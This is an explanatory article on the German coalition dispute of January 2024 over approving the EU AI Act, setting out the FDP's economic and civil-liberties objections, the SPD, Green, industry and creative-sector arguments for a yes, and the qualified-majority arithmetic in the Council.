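# The January 2024 German coalition dispute over approving the EU AI Act

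## The law, the coalition and the decision due in February 2024

In January 2024 the three parties in Germany's government disagreed over whether to approve the final text of the AI Act, the European Union's regulation on artificial intelligence. The Social Democrats (SPD) and the Greens wanted to vote yes. The Free Democrats (FDP), a pro-business liberal party, held out for lighter rules, and their digital minister, Volker Wissing, was the most insistent. The member states' ambassadors were due to vote in Brussels on 2 February. If the parties still disagreed by then, Germany would probably abstain, which would have the same effect as voting no.

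The three parties had governed together since December 2021 as the traffic-light coalition, named after the parties' colours. The vote they were arguing about came near the end of a long procedure. A law like the AI Act needs the approval of the European Parliament and of the Council, where the governments of the 27 EU member states sit. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act in April 2021. The Council settled its position in December 2022 and the Parliament in June 2023, and negotiators for the three institutions then worked out a common text in a trilogue, a series of closed meetings. That text went first to Coreper, the committee of the governments' ambassadors, and only later to ministers for formal adoption. In practice, a government that wanted to block the deal had to do so in Coreper.

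### Risk tiers, and two subjects that strained them

The AI Act is written as product law. The duties it sets for an AI system depend on what people use the system for, and they grow with the risk. It bans some uses outright, such as social scoring, the rating of people by their behaviour. Companies may sell high-risk systems, and authorities may use them, under certain conditions. The high-risk category covers AI in products that already need an outside safety check under other EU rules, and systems for sensitive areas listed in an annex, such as education, recruitment and policing. Providers of these systems must manage risks, control data quality, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible. The Act also sets lighter transparency duties, such as labelling deepfakes, and places no new obligations on most other software.

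The timetable also differs by tier. Luca Bertuzzi (2024), a reporter for the news site Euractiv, wrote that the bans would apply six months after the law's entry into force, the duties for AI models after a year and most of the rest after two years. The rules for AI in products that need an outside check under other EU rules would apply after three years.

General-purpose AI models, usually called foundation models in the 2023 debate, fit badly into this scheme. A model such as GPT-4 can draft a letter or sort job applications, and its developer does not know which a customer will choose. Lawmakers can regulate a recruitment tool once somebody builds it on the model, or they can put duties on the model's developer from the start. According to the CDU/CSU-Fraktion's *Europäische KI-Verordnung* (2023), a motion by the conservative opposition in the Bundestag, the German parliament, the Council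 had largely kept generative AI out of its December 2022 version and wanted the Commission to study the effects first. Then ChatGPT reached 100 million users, and the European Parliament wrote duties for foundation models into its own version.

The other hard subject was remote biometric identification, which means recognizing people at a distance, for example by their faces. The dispute was over police use. Software that scans a public square live checks everyone who walks through it, whereas investigators who search a finished recording may be looking for one suspect. How much that difference matters was also disputed. *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*, published during the trilogue by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, includes both subjects among the main obstacles to a deal.

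### How Germany arrives at a vote

Wissing was digital minister, but he was not in charge of the AI Act. When the coalition took office, Chancellor Olaf Scholz issued a decree that turned the transport ministry into a ministry for digital affairs and transport and gave it responsibility for national, European and international digital policy. In a written answer to the opposition, the federal government listed the subjects that had moved there from the economics ministry: the principles of digital policy, data protection in telecommunications, much of cybersecurity and a few smaller subjects (Bundesregierung, 2022). The list did not include artificial intelligence. The economics and justice ministries would jointly draw up the German position on the AI Act until the negotiations ended, and all other ministries would take part.

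The government gave no reason for this. The reference to ongoing negotiations suggests that nobody wanted to change the lead halfway through. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Wissing's ministry got the lead on the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms that was also still under negotiation. Party balance may also have been a factor, since the Greens held the economics ministry and the FDP the justice ministry. In its motion, the CDU/CSU treated the double lead as a symptom of discord among the coalition parties and complained that this discord was weakening Germany's influence in Brussels.

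Telecommunications ministers handle the AI Act in the Council, and Wissing's ministry represented Germany there. Its role was to present a position that the government had already agreed, according to an earlier government answer summarised in a question printed in the Bundesregierung's *Nationale Umsetzung des AI Act in Deutschland* (2024). The opposition had wrongly taken the ministry's role to mean that it would conduct the real negotiations. The minutes of the Bundestag's digital committee, *Protokollauszug der 49. Sitzung* (2023), record that a deputy asked who was responsible for what. Benjamin Brake, a department head in the digital ministry, pointed to his colleagues from economics and justice as the leads on the AI Act and said that his own ministry looked after the AI talks among the G7 countries.

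Wissing did not lead on the AI Act, but he could still delay Germany's decision. The *Koalitionsvertrag 2021–2025* (2021), the agreement on which the three parties founded their government, requires the cabinet to decide by consensus, with no coalition partner outvoted. Its passage on European policy commits the government to a united front towards its European partners, with ministers coordinating among themselves and with the chancellor. The passage does not specify what happens if that coordination fails.

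The political scientist Andreas Wimmel notes in *„The German Vote“ im Rat der Europäischen Union* that coalition agreements or similar arrangements usually oblige a minister to abstain in the Council when the partners have found no common line. Abstaining avoids overriding either the party that objects or the other two. Wimmel calls abstention a weakened form of opposition, but it is weaker only as a signal. The Council counts the votes in favour, and an abstention, like a no, adds nothing to that count.

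This happens often enough that officials in Brussels speak of a "German vote". They complain partly that German governments signal support during negotiations and then back out shortly before the end. The reputation is exaggerated but has some basis. Wimmel tested it on all Council decisions made by qualified majority (the usual voting rule, which weighs both states and population) from 2010 to 2023. Poland, Hungary and above all the United Kingdom were outvoted more often than Germany. But Germany has the largest population in the Union, which ought to make negotiators eager to accommodate it, and its governments have been consistently pro-European. Given those advantages, its record was surprisingly poor.

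In the same weeks, the FDP also refused its consent to the EU's supply chain directive, which was to hold large companies responsible for human rights and environmental abuses among their suppliers. A vote planned for early February was postponed because, without Germany, the majority would probably have fallen short. The directive passed in March, after the text was changed and Italy dropped its opposition. Germany still abstained and was outvoted. The dispute made the threat of a German abstention on the AI Act credible.

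### What Germany had asked for before

Germany had doubts about the AI Act before the dispute of January 2024. In November 2022 the ambassadors, including Germany's, accepted the Council's draft position, though Table.Media's *AI Act still about details* (2022) reported that Germany did not regard it as final. The ministers adopted it unanimously on 6 December. Germany voted for it and added a short declaration to the minutes, which the Council of the European Union's *Statement by Germany* (2022) reproduces. In the declaration, Germany supports the text but sees "some need for improvements", refers to written comments of 8 November and trusts that the coming negotiations will take them up.

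One of those improvements was a ban on real-time biometric identification in public, which would still allow identification afterwards from recordings, according to *Germany positioned to dig heels in over EU's AI Act biometrics use*, a report in the trade publication Biometric Update that drew on documents Euractiv had seen. The coalition had seemed to promise a broader ban in 2021. Biometric Update's *Incoming German gov backs EU ban on AI public facial recognition* reported then that a member of the European Parliament had welcomed the new government's demand that European law rule out biometric recognition in public spaces.

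Left party deputies accused the government of breaking its coalition agreement. The Bundesregierung (2023) denied this. It said the agreement rejected biometric recording for surveillance, and that Germany had only asked that EU law not exclude identification after the fact, for instance when investigators evaluate evidence. Any use by German authorities would still need a basis in national law that satisfied the constitution.

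The distinction was hard to define. In the digital committee on 15 November 2023, Anke Domscheit-Berg of the Left asked when "retrospective" begins, and whether half a minute was enough. Malte Büttner of the justice ministry replied that real time ends once the recording is complete, and that a recording is not complete after each frame. Anna Christmann, the economics ministry's commissioner for the digital economy, instead emphasised whether the state has a concrete reason to examine particular footage. Domscheit-Berg objected that the police could store video from every demonstration and run a database of wanted people over it the next day, which would count as having a reason but would still search everybody. Armand Zorn, a deputy of the SPD, which was part of the governing majority, asked twice whether a judge would have to approve such searches and got no clear answer.

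The coalition looked more united on foundation models. The Bundestag's *Debatte über die Europäische KI-Verordnung* (2023) reports that Theurer of the FDP, for the digital ministry, and Brantner of the Greens, for the economics ministry, both defended the risk-based approach in October 2023. In the November committee meeting, Christmann explained that the government wanted to apply this approach to foundation models by separating their development from their application. Developers would have to provide transparency and some general information, while the AI Act's main obligations would fall on whoever put a model to a particular use.

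That same month Germany joined France and Italy in pushing for even lighter rules, under which these models would be regulated only through codes of conduct. According to Bertuzzi, the three countries did not want to hold back Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, young companies that might one day challenge the American ones. Christmann had already faced this charge in the committee, where a deputy put to her an accusation by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of machine learning, that governments were undermining the negotiations for the sake of national champions such as Aleph Alpha. She did not mention the company in her answer, but said that Germany wanted the best conditions for those who develop AI models in Europe.

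The German AI Association (2023), which represents AI companies, sided with the three governments on principle. It wanted the law to stay close to the Commission's original design, a technology-neutral regulation of products according to their risk. In its view, duties that apply to a model regardless of its use are inconsistent with the risk tiers.

The European Parliament would not accept this, because its negotiators thought it wrong to exempt the most powerful AI and leave the burden with the smaller firms that build on it. Their objection has some merit even from a business point of view, since a company that buys access to a model and sells a high-risk product has to document things that only the developer knows. For this reason the CDU/CSU, which generally opposes heavy regulation, had asked in its motion for binding documentation duties on the very largest developers.

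Three of the biggest member states opposed statutory rules, so no qualified majority for them was in sight. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reported on 21 November that the Parliament's negotiators had cancelled a meeting the day before. Maximilian Henning recalled on the German news site netzpolitik.org that some observers had feared the whole law might fail over the demand.

In January, the parties disagreed over whether the compromise was good enough to sign. A Green-led ministry had helped to promote Germany's position the previous autumn, so the dispute was not between one party that had wanted lighter rules for models and two that had not.

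### From the deal of 8 December to the last week of January

The trilogue ended on 8 December 2023 after about 36 hours of negotiation. The negotiators reached a provisional agreement on general-purpose AI models after about 22 hours, but disagreement over law enforcement then forced them to stop and rest. The compromise imposes transparency duties on all such models and additional obligations on the most capable ones, which the law describes as posing a "systemic risk". The negotiators did not adopt the proposal to rely on codes of conduct alone. They kept several exceptions for the police. According to Bertuzzi, the French, German and Italian governments received the result coldly.

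At that point the negotiators had agreed on the main disputed points. Turning that agreement into legal text took more than a month. The operative articles were no longer open, so some governments tried informally to influence the preamble during that time. In January Belgium took over the Council presidency from Spain. It resisted larger changes, which might have led the Parliament to withdraw its agreement, and asked the member states to accept or reject the text as it stood.

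Outsiders knew little about the Act's wording until 22 January, when the full text, several hundred pages long, leaked through Euractiv. The KI Bundesverband (2024), the German AI Association, welcomed it the next day as the first reliable version after weeks of uncertainty. In its first remarks, the association complained that the parts on high-risk uses and generative AI amounted in places to blanket regulation of a technology. It described the legislative process as already finished and did not ask Germany to vote against the Act. It mainly asked that authorities apply the law evenly across Europe.

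On 24 January, nine days before the ambassadors' vote, the Belgian presidency formally presented the text at a technical meeting in Brussels. Most member states maintained reservations because they had not had time to study the text. A German reservation was therefore not unusual in itself, but more reading time would not necessarily solve the German problem.

By 29 January the ministries had still not agreed on a position. Table.Media's *AI Act could fail in the Council* (2024) reported that the SPD and the Greens supported the compromise and the FDP resisted it, with Wissing's ministry leading the resistance. The Chancellery had intervened, and other governments were waiting to see what Germany would do.

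## Why the Free Democrats hesitated to approve the text

The FDP had two complaints about the AI Act. Wissing thought the text put too many duties on companies, while Svenja Hahn, an FDP member of the European Parliament who had followed the negotiations for the liberal group there, thought it did not restrict the police enough. Both complaints were reasons to withhold approval, but lighter rules would have satisfied only Wissing.

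### Wissing's economic case

Wissing explained his position to the Bundestag's digital committee on 13 December 2023, five days after the trilogue ended. According to the minutes, *Protokollauszug der 54. Sitzung* (2023), he thought it right to seek a European solution but did not want Europe to become the most strictly regulated market. In a parliamentary question printed by the Bundestag, the CDU/CSU credited him with warning since January 2023 against an Act that relied mainly on bans, but complained that he had started very late.

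Wissing preferred a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. He had proposed one to the G7 digital ministers, and the G7 governments adopted a voluntary code in October 2023. He argued that a common code gives developers in different countries the same conditions, and that governments can control AI's safety risks only by acting globally. Both points are reasonable, but a company that ignores a voluntary code faces no penalty, and China is not in the G7.

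His main worry about the Act itself was that it might regulate the technology instead of its applications. He told the committee that nobody could really estimate how far such rules would reach. AI changes so fast, he said, that Europe might soon have outdated rules, and developers might leave.

Wissing also feared that Germany's medium-sized companies would be slow to adopt AI. Maximilian Funke-Kaiser, an FDP deputy, cited an estimate that German economic output would grow by 330 billion euros if half of all companies used it. Wissing replied that not using AI was also a risk, because those companies would become less competitive. This is an argument against the Act only if the Act discourages companies from using AI, which Wissing did not try to show at the hearing.

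He declined to judge the result because the full text did not exist yet, and added that people would otherwise quickly accuse him of wanting to reject the compromise. They had some grounds to, because before the final trilogue he had called a possible failure of the Act less dramatic than getting it wrong, as Barbara Benkstein, a deputy of the far-right AfD, reminded the committee. Franziska Brantner, the Green state secretary in the economics ministry, agreed with him that one has to go on negotiating before accepting something bad. In December the coalition partners still agreed on this principle, but they later differed over whether the text was good enough.

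Most of Wissing's recorded complaints about small firms and double regulation date from the end of the dispute or later. Double regulation means that a product already subject to sector rules, such as a medical device, must also meet the AI Act's requirements. On the day he gave way, Wissing promised to avoid it as far as possible when Germany applied the law, as quoted in Bloomberg's *Germany to Back EU AI Act as Digital Ministry Drops Opposition* (2024). After the Act entered into force in August 2024, he told the German Press Agency that start-ups do not essentially want to employ lawyers, according to Aussiedlerbote's *Wissing*, a reprint of the interview.

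Industry associations made similar complaints. On the day of the ambassadors' vote, the German digital industry association Bitkom predicted in its statement *EU-Mitgliedsstaaten wollen heute AI Act zustimmen* (2024) that the Act in its current form would hardly bring more legal certainty. Bitkom asked for a workable interpretation of the rules but did not ask Germany to vote no.

### What the Act demands of model developers

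Shortly before Wissing spoke on 13 December, Brantner and Klaus Meyer-Cabri, a department head in the justice ministry, had given the same committee a much more favourable account of the deal. Brantner called the outcome "sehr nah" (very close) to what Germany had proposed on both foundation models and biometrics, and said she had expected worse. She welcomed the exclusion of research and development from the Act and its provision for regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can try out AI under supervision. Both stressed that their assessment was provisional, because they had heard some results only orally and had seen fragments of others in writing.

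The Act divides general-purpose AI models into two tiers, with stricter rules for models with systemic risk. Every developer who puts a general-purpose model on the European market must keep technical documentation, provide information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source models are exempt from some of these requirements. Developers of models with systemic risk must also test them, reduce the risks the tests reveal, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks.

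The law separates the tiers by the computing power used to train a model. It presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single calculations such as an addition or a multiplication). Funke-Kaiser asked which models were above the threshold, and Brantner answered that she knew of GPT-4 and Google's Gemini. Parsa Marvi, an SPD deputy, doubted the measure because the trend was towards smaller models, and suggested considering how much people use a model instead. Brantner replied that computing power would not be the only criterion and that the number of users could also count. The adopted Act allows the European Commission to move a model into the upper tier based on criteria such as the number of users, and to change the threshold without a new law. These powers partly address Wissing's fear that the rules would soon become outdated.

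Codes of practice detail how a company can meet its duties under the Act. Developers and other experts draft them, the Commission examines them, and a developer who follows a code can cite it as evidence of compliance. A code is easier to revise than a law, which Brantner said was why Germany had pushed for codes. These codes differ from the one Wissing had promoted in the G7, because a developer who refuses to sign still has every duty in the Act and must show compliance in another way.

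Deputies of the CDU/CSU did not share Brantner's satisfaction. Reinhard Brandl said that large parts of the November position paper by Germany, France and Italy were missing from the result. Brantner disagreed, saying the paper had made a noticeable difference compared with the original positions of the Parliament and the Council. Meyer-Cabri said the three governments had wanted "mandatory self-regulation" for models and had obtained lighter rules than the Parliament had planned.

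Both sides were partly right. The Act used the method Germany wanted, with codes and a lighter regime for most models, but it also imposed statutory duties, which the three governments had tried to prevent. These duties apply to a model regardless of its use, so Wissing's objection holds in principle, but it had little practical importance in January 2024. The stricter tier covered two American models that Brantner could name, and the law mostly requires paperwork for the others. The burden was likely to grow unless the Commission raised the computing threshold for the stricter tier, because more models would cross it as developers used more computing power for training.

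### Small firms and double regulation

The objections about small firms and double regulation are stronger. Philipp Hacker, a professor of law at the European University Viadrina in Frankfurt an der Oder, assessed the leaked text at a press briefing on 25 January, three days after it became public. According to the transcript, Science Media Center Germany's *Endspurt beim AI Act* (2024), Hacker, unlike Wissing, found the rules for models narrow and fairly proportionate, and he welcomed the likely failure of the German, French and Italian opposition to them.

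Hacker, however, largely agreed with the FDP about double regulation. He thought the Act's drafters had not properly fitted it to existing rules in areas such as medical devices, banking, lending and insurance. A company that makes diagnostic software, for example, has to satisfy both the medical device rules and the AI Act, and where the two set similar requirements in different ways, it does the work twice. Hacker called the resulting bureaucracy unnecessary and harmful to innovation. EU lawmakers later accepted part of this criticism. Table.Media's *AI Omnibus* (2026) reported that they agreed in May 2026 to stop automatically classifying AI covered by the Machinery Regulation as high-risk.

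Hacker also expected significant compliance costs. Large companies can afford them, and start-ups that develop top-level foundation models usually can too, because developing such a model is so expensive anyway. The costs weigh most on small and medium-sized firms with high-risk products, often in fields such as medicine and education, where Hacker saw an urgent need for AI because skilled workers are scarce.

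Wissing wanted the law to regulate applications, not the technology itself, but the small firms he was worried about mostly make applications, so a lighter regime for model developers does little for them. In December, Brantner had defended the transparency duties as a help to smaller companies, which depend on information from the developers. A better fit between the high-risk rules and existing sector laws would have helped these firms most, but Germany's initiative the previous autumn had been about foundation models instead.

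Björn Ommer, a computer scientist at LMU Munich whose group developed the image generator Stable Diffusion, spoke at the same briefing. The Act's vagueness concerned him more than its strictness. The text makes special provision for small firms, but Ommer could not find in it how this would work. Large companies have legal departments that can deal with unclear rules, but small ones may decide that the risk is too great, and the Act would then protect the companies it was supposed to restrain. He described the fear, with some exaggeration, as needing more lawyers than developers. He thought it too early to say whether this would happen, because so much depended on technical standards and guidelines that nobody had written yet.

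Hacker would have preferred a leaner law that relied more on existing rules about results, such as the bans on discrimination, and prescribed fewer steps for developers. Wissing could have agreed with that. But Hacker wanted to keep special rules for a few grave dangers, including bioterrorism and weak cybersecurity. One of his examples was a hidden flaw in a foundation model that spreads to every product built on it. Despite his criticism, he thought Europe was better off with this text than with none.

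### Buschmann and the justice ministry

The justice minister, Marco Buschmann, was the other FDP cabinet member with a direct interest in the Act. His formal role was larger than Wissing's, since his ministry led the negotiations together with the economics ministry. No statement by him on the Act from January 2024 is readily available. When Table.Media described the FDP's resistance on 29 January, it singled out Wissing's ministry and did not name Buschmann.

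In December, Buschmann's ministry had sounded content. Meyer-Cabri thanked the economics ministry for its cooperation and called the bans on emotion recognition at work and in education a good start. But he also said that Wissing had spoken for the whole government when he said the result had to be good, and that the whole government would have to check the text against that standard once it arrived. Buschmann's own first traceable comment dates from 2 February, after the ambassadors had voted, when an economics ministry press release, BMWK (2024), quoted him calling it a good day for innovation.

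Buschmann may have had doubts in January and kept them within the government, or he may have stayed quiet to avoid contradicting a colleague from his own party. The available evidence does not show which explanation is correct, and none of it suggests that he opposed the Act.

### Hahn's objection and the rules on facial recognition

Hahn objected instead to a change in the rules on facial recognition. She said the legal text of 22 December let the police run it on stored footage without a court's approval. Table.Media reported on 12 January that she found it "unspeakable" how the final text departed from the trilogue deal on crucial points, and that she blamed the Spanish Council presidency. Biometric Update's *AI Act facial recognition loopholes are an ‘attack on civil rights’*, drawing on Politico's reporting, quotes her warning of a use of the technology otherwise known only from authoritarian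 states such as China.

Other accounts from December lend her some support. In *The Member States' Wish List*, Henning published a proposal that the Council had made during the trilogue. The Parliament wanted a judge to authorise searches of stored video, while the Council wanted only to classify such systems as high-risk and have the authorities notified. First reports of the compromise suggested that police could search recordings for convicted persons or people suspected of a serious crime. Meyer-Cabri told the digital committee that a judge would have to approve these searches too, "as far as we have heard". Later in the same hearing he dropped the qualification and called this requirement an important barrier against loopholes. Hahn was not alone in her understanding of the deal, but Meyer-Cabri had no full text, and an oral account of a day-and-a-half negotiation is weak evidence of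 exactly what the negotiators agreed.

The rules for live identification are stricter. The Act forbids the police to use it in public spaces, with exceptions for three purposes:

- to search for missing persons and for victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation
- to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life, or a terrorist attack
- to find suspects in serious crimes on a fixed list, if the crime carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

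The police may look only for a particular person and need authorisation beforehand. In an urgent case they can begin without it, but they must apply within 24 hours, and if the application is refused, they must stop and delete the results. The Council's proposal had allowed 48 hours and a longer list of crimes, including arson and computer crime.

Germany had wanted a ban without exceptions. Meyer-Cabri told the committee that there had been no majority for one in the Council, and that France in particular had wanted to keep the option because of the Olympic Games in Paris. He still considered the result close to the German position, partly because of the role of the judge. He was too optimistic about this, since an independent administrative authority can also give the authorisation. Hacker saw a danger in that, because authorities in Poland and Hungary that were independent on paper had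 quickly ceased to be so in fact. The provision was probably not a late change, since Meyer-Cabri already mentioned a phrase about "other authorities" on 13 December, when Marvi asked whether Germany could count on a judge. He attributed the phrase to the legal systems of other states.

The adopted Act has a weaker rule for searches of recordings, in Article 26(10). When the police look for a particular suspect or convicted person, they need authorisation from a court or from an administrative authority whose decision a court can review. They may request it up to 48 hours after they start. They need no authorisation for a search to identify a possible suspect for the first time on the basis of verifiable facts connected with the offence. The crime does not have to be on the list of serious crimes. The Act does forbid untargeted searches that have no link to a crime, a threat or a missing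 person.

Hahn's complaint is correct in substance, but "without court approval" is too sweeping. An investigator who has a shop camera's picture of an unknown thief can run it through a database without asking anyone. To follow a known suspect through stored footage, the investigator needs permission, though possibly not from a judge. Hacker also found the rules on recordings much too weak. He feared that the police might wait a few days and then do with the recording what they could not do live, including for political purposes. Anke Domscheit-Berg had described almost the same workaround to the digital committee in November.

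The German government could not easily object to this part of the text, because it had wanted such searches to remain possible. But it had not asked for weak safeguards, and a supporter of the searches could still want a judge to approve them.

Germany could also set stricter limits than the Act does. The police may use facial recognition only where national law permits it, and a state may add conditions or refuse altogether. In *Menschenrechte schützen, biometrische Fernidentifizierung verbieten*, an open letter to members of the Bundestag, the German civil rights organisation Humanistische Union points out that this freedom covers both live and later identification, and asks members to ban both completely. The government could therefore have addressed much of Hahn's concern through national law without delaying the Act. Asked in December whether the government planned stricter limits, Brantner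 said it was too early to tell.

But German law does not protect Germans in other countries. Maximilian Mordhorst, an FDP deputy, said at the hearing that people travel freely within the EU and could come under surveillance in a country whose government cares less about civil rights. Brantner answered that no one could judge whether there were loopholes without the text. Hacker took the worry seriously once he had the text, because national authorities supervise compliance with the rules. He imagined a Hungarian authority having to check whether the Hungarian police were using facial recognition against members of the opposition at demonstrations.

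Something close to what Mordhorst and Hacker had feared happened the following year, and the Act did not prevent it. In March 2025 the Hungarian parliament rushed through amendments against LGBTQ demonstrations that also extended facial recognition, according to *Hungary’s new biometric surveillance laws violate the AI Act* (2025), an analysis by EDRi, a network of digital rights organisations. The organisations nevertheless based their legal argument against the amendments on the AI Act, which they could not have done if the member states had rejected it in February 2024.

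## Why Social Democrats, Greens and others wanted a yes

Few of those who wanted the government to approve the AI Act were fully satisfied with it. The SPD had asked for tighter limits on biometric surveillance, authors and musicians wanted to know more about training data, and the association of AI companies disliked the Act's definition of AI. They still thought rejecting it would be worse, or at least riskier. Wissing had come to the opposite conclusion before the final trilogue.

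### Protection of fundamental rights

Parsa Marvi and Armand Zorn, who handled the Act for the SPD's parliamentary group, were relieved that the government had finally agreed. In *„Ja“ zum europäischen AI Act* (Marvi and Zorn 2024), published on the day of the ambassadors' vote, they argued that Europe needed the law to protect people from discrimination, widespread surveillance and manipulation, and that it would be "fatal" to drop the results of years of negotiation because of the compromises in them.

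German law already forbids discrimination, whether or not the employer uses software. The law professor Philipp Hacker explained at the Science Media Center Germany briefing on 25 January that a company whose software ranks job applicants unfairly is liable even without intent or fault. But such software is complex, and people often cannot tell how it reached a result. The Act therefore starts earlier, by requiring developers to use training data that represent the people the system will assess and to disclose known biases. The SPD's argument is strongest here, because the existing rules about results, on which Hacker wanted to rely more, do little for victims who never find out that they have a claim.

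AlgorithmWatch's *AI Act about to finally become law?* (2024), a press release from a Berlin organisation that campaigns on automated decisions, lists other gains. Some users of high-risk systems must assess the effects on fundamental rights, and people affected by a decision can complain and ask for an explanation. Hacker called the right to an explanation a toothless tiger and said that courts already read more into the EU's data protection law. AlgorithmWatch also saw large loopholes. Developers have a say in whether their own systems count as high-risk, and there are exceptions for national security, policing and migration. It feared that the Act might even help legitimise surveillance, and it did not call for a yes or a no.

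Surveillance was the hardest subject for the SPD and the Greens, because both had wanted stricter rules than they got. Tobias Bacherle, a Green deputy, told the Bundestag's digital committee in December that it was worrying that negotiators had had to discuss biometric surveillance at all. In the same exchange, he said he hoped the text would be approved quickly. Marvi and Zorn said that member states could go further than the Act on biometric identification and protection at work, and that they wanted to use this freedom. A German government could add its own limits with or without the Act, but the Act also set a minimum for the other 26 countries. Hacker found that minimum too weak but still considered it better than nothing.

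### Legal certainty

The second argument was that the law would give businesses legal certainty. According to the Bundestag's minutes of the December hearing, Tabea Rößner, the Green chair of the committee, thought it right to conclude the negotiations above all for this reason. She disagreed with Thomas Jarzombek of the CDU/CSU, who called the deal the "worst of both worlds" since it allowed an infrastructure for biometric recognition and also covered foundation models with bureaucracy. Björn Ommer, the computer scientist who spoke alongside Hacker, said a clear law would help a small company raise money for a product, or abandon it early if the law did not allow it.

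On 30 January Ralf Wintergerst, the president of the industry association Bitkom, said that German approval could improve the legal certainty that companies urgently needed, though much would depend on how authorities applied the Act (Bitkom (2024)). Three days later his colleague Susanne Dehmel sounded gloomier in Bitkom's *Umsetzung des AI Acts entscheidet über Europas Chancen bei KI* (2024), which predicts that the Act would hardly make the law more certain. The two statements can be reconciled, because after a yes companies would know that the law was coming and roughly when, but not exactly what they had to do.

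Ommer worried that courts would end up answering that question. Hacker considered some vagueness unavoidable in a law that has to fit future technology, and he hoped technical standards and official guidelines would reduce it. Good standards would turn a phrase like "human in the loop" into measurements that an engineer can use. But the standards had to be ready before the duties applied, and Hacker thought time was short. Rößner saw a similar problem with enforcement. Right after praising the legal certainty, she asked how the government would organise supervision in a country with about 200 product safety authorities.

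The German AI Association, whose roughly 450 member companies had an interest in lighter rules, also preferred an imperfect law to continued uncertainty. On 26 January it said it had noted the dispute over German approval "with some astonishment" (KI Bundesverband, 2024). It criticised several parts of the Act, especially the definition of AI, without explaining its objection to the definition. But it asked whether the Act's failure might do greater collateral damage. European elections were due in June, followed by the formation of a new Commission, which could mean months of uncertainty for conventional companies that wanted to introduce AI products. The government had to consider whether a political signal justified that uncertainty.

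The association called rejection risky but did not demand a yes, and it insisted that lawmakers would have to clarify and adjust the Act quickly after adoption. It added that surveillance of public spaces was a question of security policy, which the responsible bodies should settle separately. Even so, the statement weakened Wissing's position, because he was holding out on behalf of companies like its members. The association had backed the German, French and Italian push for lighter rules on models two months earlier, but it was now warning about the consequences of holding out too long.

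### The creative industries' appeal

The most direct appeal came from people who wanted more regulation. Initiative Urheberrecht's *Open letter to the Federal Government* (2024), also dated 26 January, went to Scholz, Buschmann, Wissing, the Green economics minister Robert Habeck and the Green state minister for culture, Claudia Roth. The initiative unites 44 associations of authors and performers with about 140,000 members. Press, publishing, film and music associations and royalty-collecting societies also signed. The signatories asked the government to make sure Germany approved the draft on 2 February, without further restrictions at the expense of artists and the media.

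Authors wanted a yes for financial reasons. A novelist can demand a licence fee from an AI developer only if she can find out that the developer used her books. The required summary of training data helps, but the final text asked for less than many authors had hoped. Hacker welcomed this change, which let a developer with 20 billion data points describe its datasets using an official template instead of checking each data point for copyright. For authors, the change makes it harder to prove that a particular work was in the data.

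The letter described the compromise as the "absolute minimum level of protection". In Initiative Urheberrecht's *AI Act wieder einen Schritt weiter* (2024), published after the vote, managing director Katharina Uppenbrink said that they had supported the text through gritted teeth, although negotiators had watered down important demands. The subtitle is "Minimalkonsens besser als kein Gesetz" (a minimal consensus is better than no law).

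The appeal also made it harder to present the dispute as one between the economy and civil rights. According to the letter, more than 1.2 million people worked in the cultural, media and creative industries, many of them in small firms or self-employed. These industries were also part of the economy, and they wanted the duties that Wissing feared would burden other businesses.

Consumer groups were less visible. The German consumer federation vzbv (2024) published its proposals for applying the Act in April, well after the vote. It urged lawmakers to use Germany's leeway to benefit consumers and warned that weak supervision would reduce trust in the state.

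### Could a German abstention have stopped the law?

Everyone who made these appeals assumed that Germany's vote mattered. Whether it did depends on the rules for a qualified majority. According to the Council of the EU's official guide, *Qualified majority*, a law needs the votes of at least 55% of member states (15 of 27), representing at least 65% of the EU's population. An abstention counts as a vote against.

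Blocking a law on grounds of population also requires at least four states to withhold their votes, and this condition was decisive here. If only three do, the law passes even if the other 24 represent less than 65% of the population. The rule prevents a few large countries from stopping everyone else.

The Council of the EU's *Council Decision (EU, Euratom) 2023/2827* (2023) lists the official population shares for 2024 as 18.72% for Germany, 15.11% for France and 13.25% for Italy. These three governments, which had opposed statutory rules for foundation models, together represented 47.08%, above the 35% threshold for blocking the Act. But blocking it also required at least four states, so the Act would have passed without their votes. Any fourth state, even Malta with 0.12%, would have given them enough to block it.

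| States not voting yes | Number | Share of population | Enough to block? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 1 | 18.72% | No |
| Germany, France, Italy | 3 | 47.08% | No |
| Germany, France, Italy, Hungary | 4 | 49.21% | Yes |
| Germany, France, Hungary, Slovakia | 4 | 37.17% | Yes |
| France, Italy, Hungary, Austria, Slovakia | 5 | 33.72% | No |

The combinations in the table are hypothetical, but each of these states had some doubts about the deal. Although Germany could not stop the law alone, even five doubtful states including France and Italy would have fallen short of the 35% needed to block it without Germany. If Germany and France had both joined, opponents could have blocked the law without Italy. Abstaining would have been enough, so a government that failed to agree on a position could have helped defeat the law without deciding to oppose it.

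People who had done the calculation had told Hacker the same about the three large states. He said they could look for partners, and that the obvious one was Hungary, which had already announced that it did not want the Act. He thought this made a German abstention less likely, because joining Hungary against the rest would use up a great deal of political capital and seriously affront Germany's European partners, even though Germany had some legitimate concerns.

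Eight days before the vote, he put the chance that the Act would pass at 85%, which left roughly one chance in seven of failure or postponement. This was an informed guess about how governments would behave, not a calculation. The estimate seems reasonable given what was known at the time. A blocking minority was possible, but several governments would have had to accept the blame for forming one.

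### Would a delay have produced a better text?

Instead of approving or rejecting the act, France, and perhaps Germany, might push for a postponement to improve particular points. Hacker thought this unlikely, but said such improvements would not be wrong in themselves.

The sceptics had a respectable case for more time. Thomas Mangin wrote in *Artificial intelligence*, a report for the news agency Agence Europe, that several member states had seen inconsistencies in the text in mid-January and feared that these would cause legal uncertainty. Supporters could hardly dismiss that concern, since legal certainty was one of their own main arguments. A draft is also easier to correct than a law in force, which companies may already have spent money to comply with. A few more months of work might have reduced some of the problems Hacker described, such as the poor fit with the rules for medical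 devices.

France and Germany, however, wanted to reopen the rules for general-purpose AI, one of the main disputes the December deal had settled. France went furthest. According to Bertuzzi, it tried to delay the ambassadors' vote and gather enough opposition to win concessions or even defeat the deal. Wissing later said he had "campaigned until the very end for more innovation-friendly rules", according to Bloomberg.

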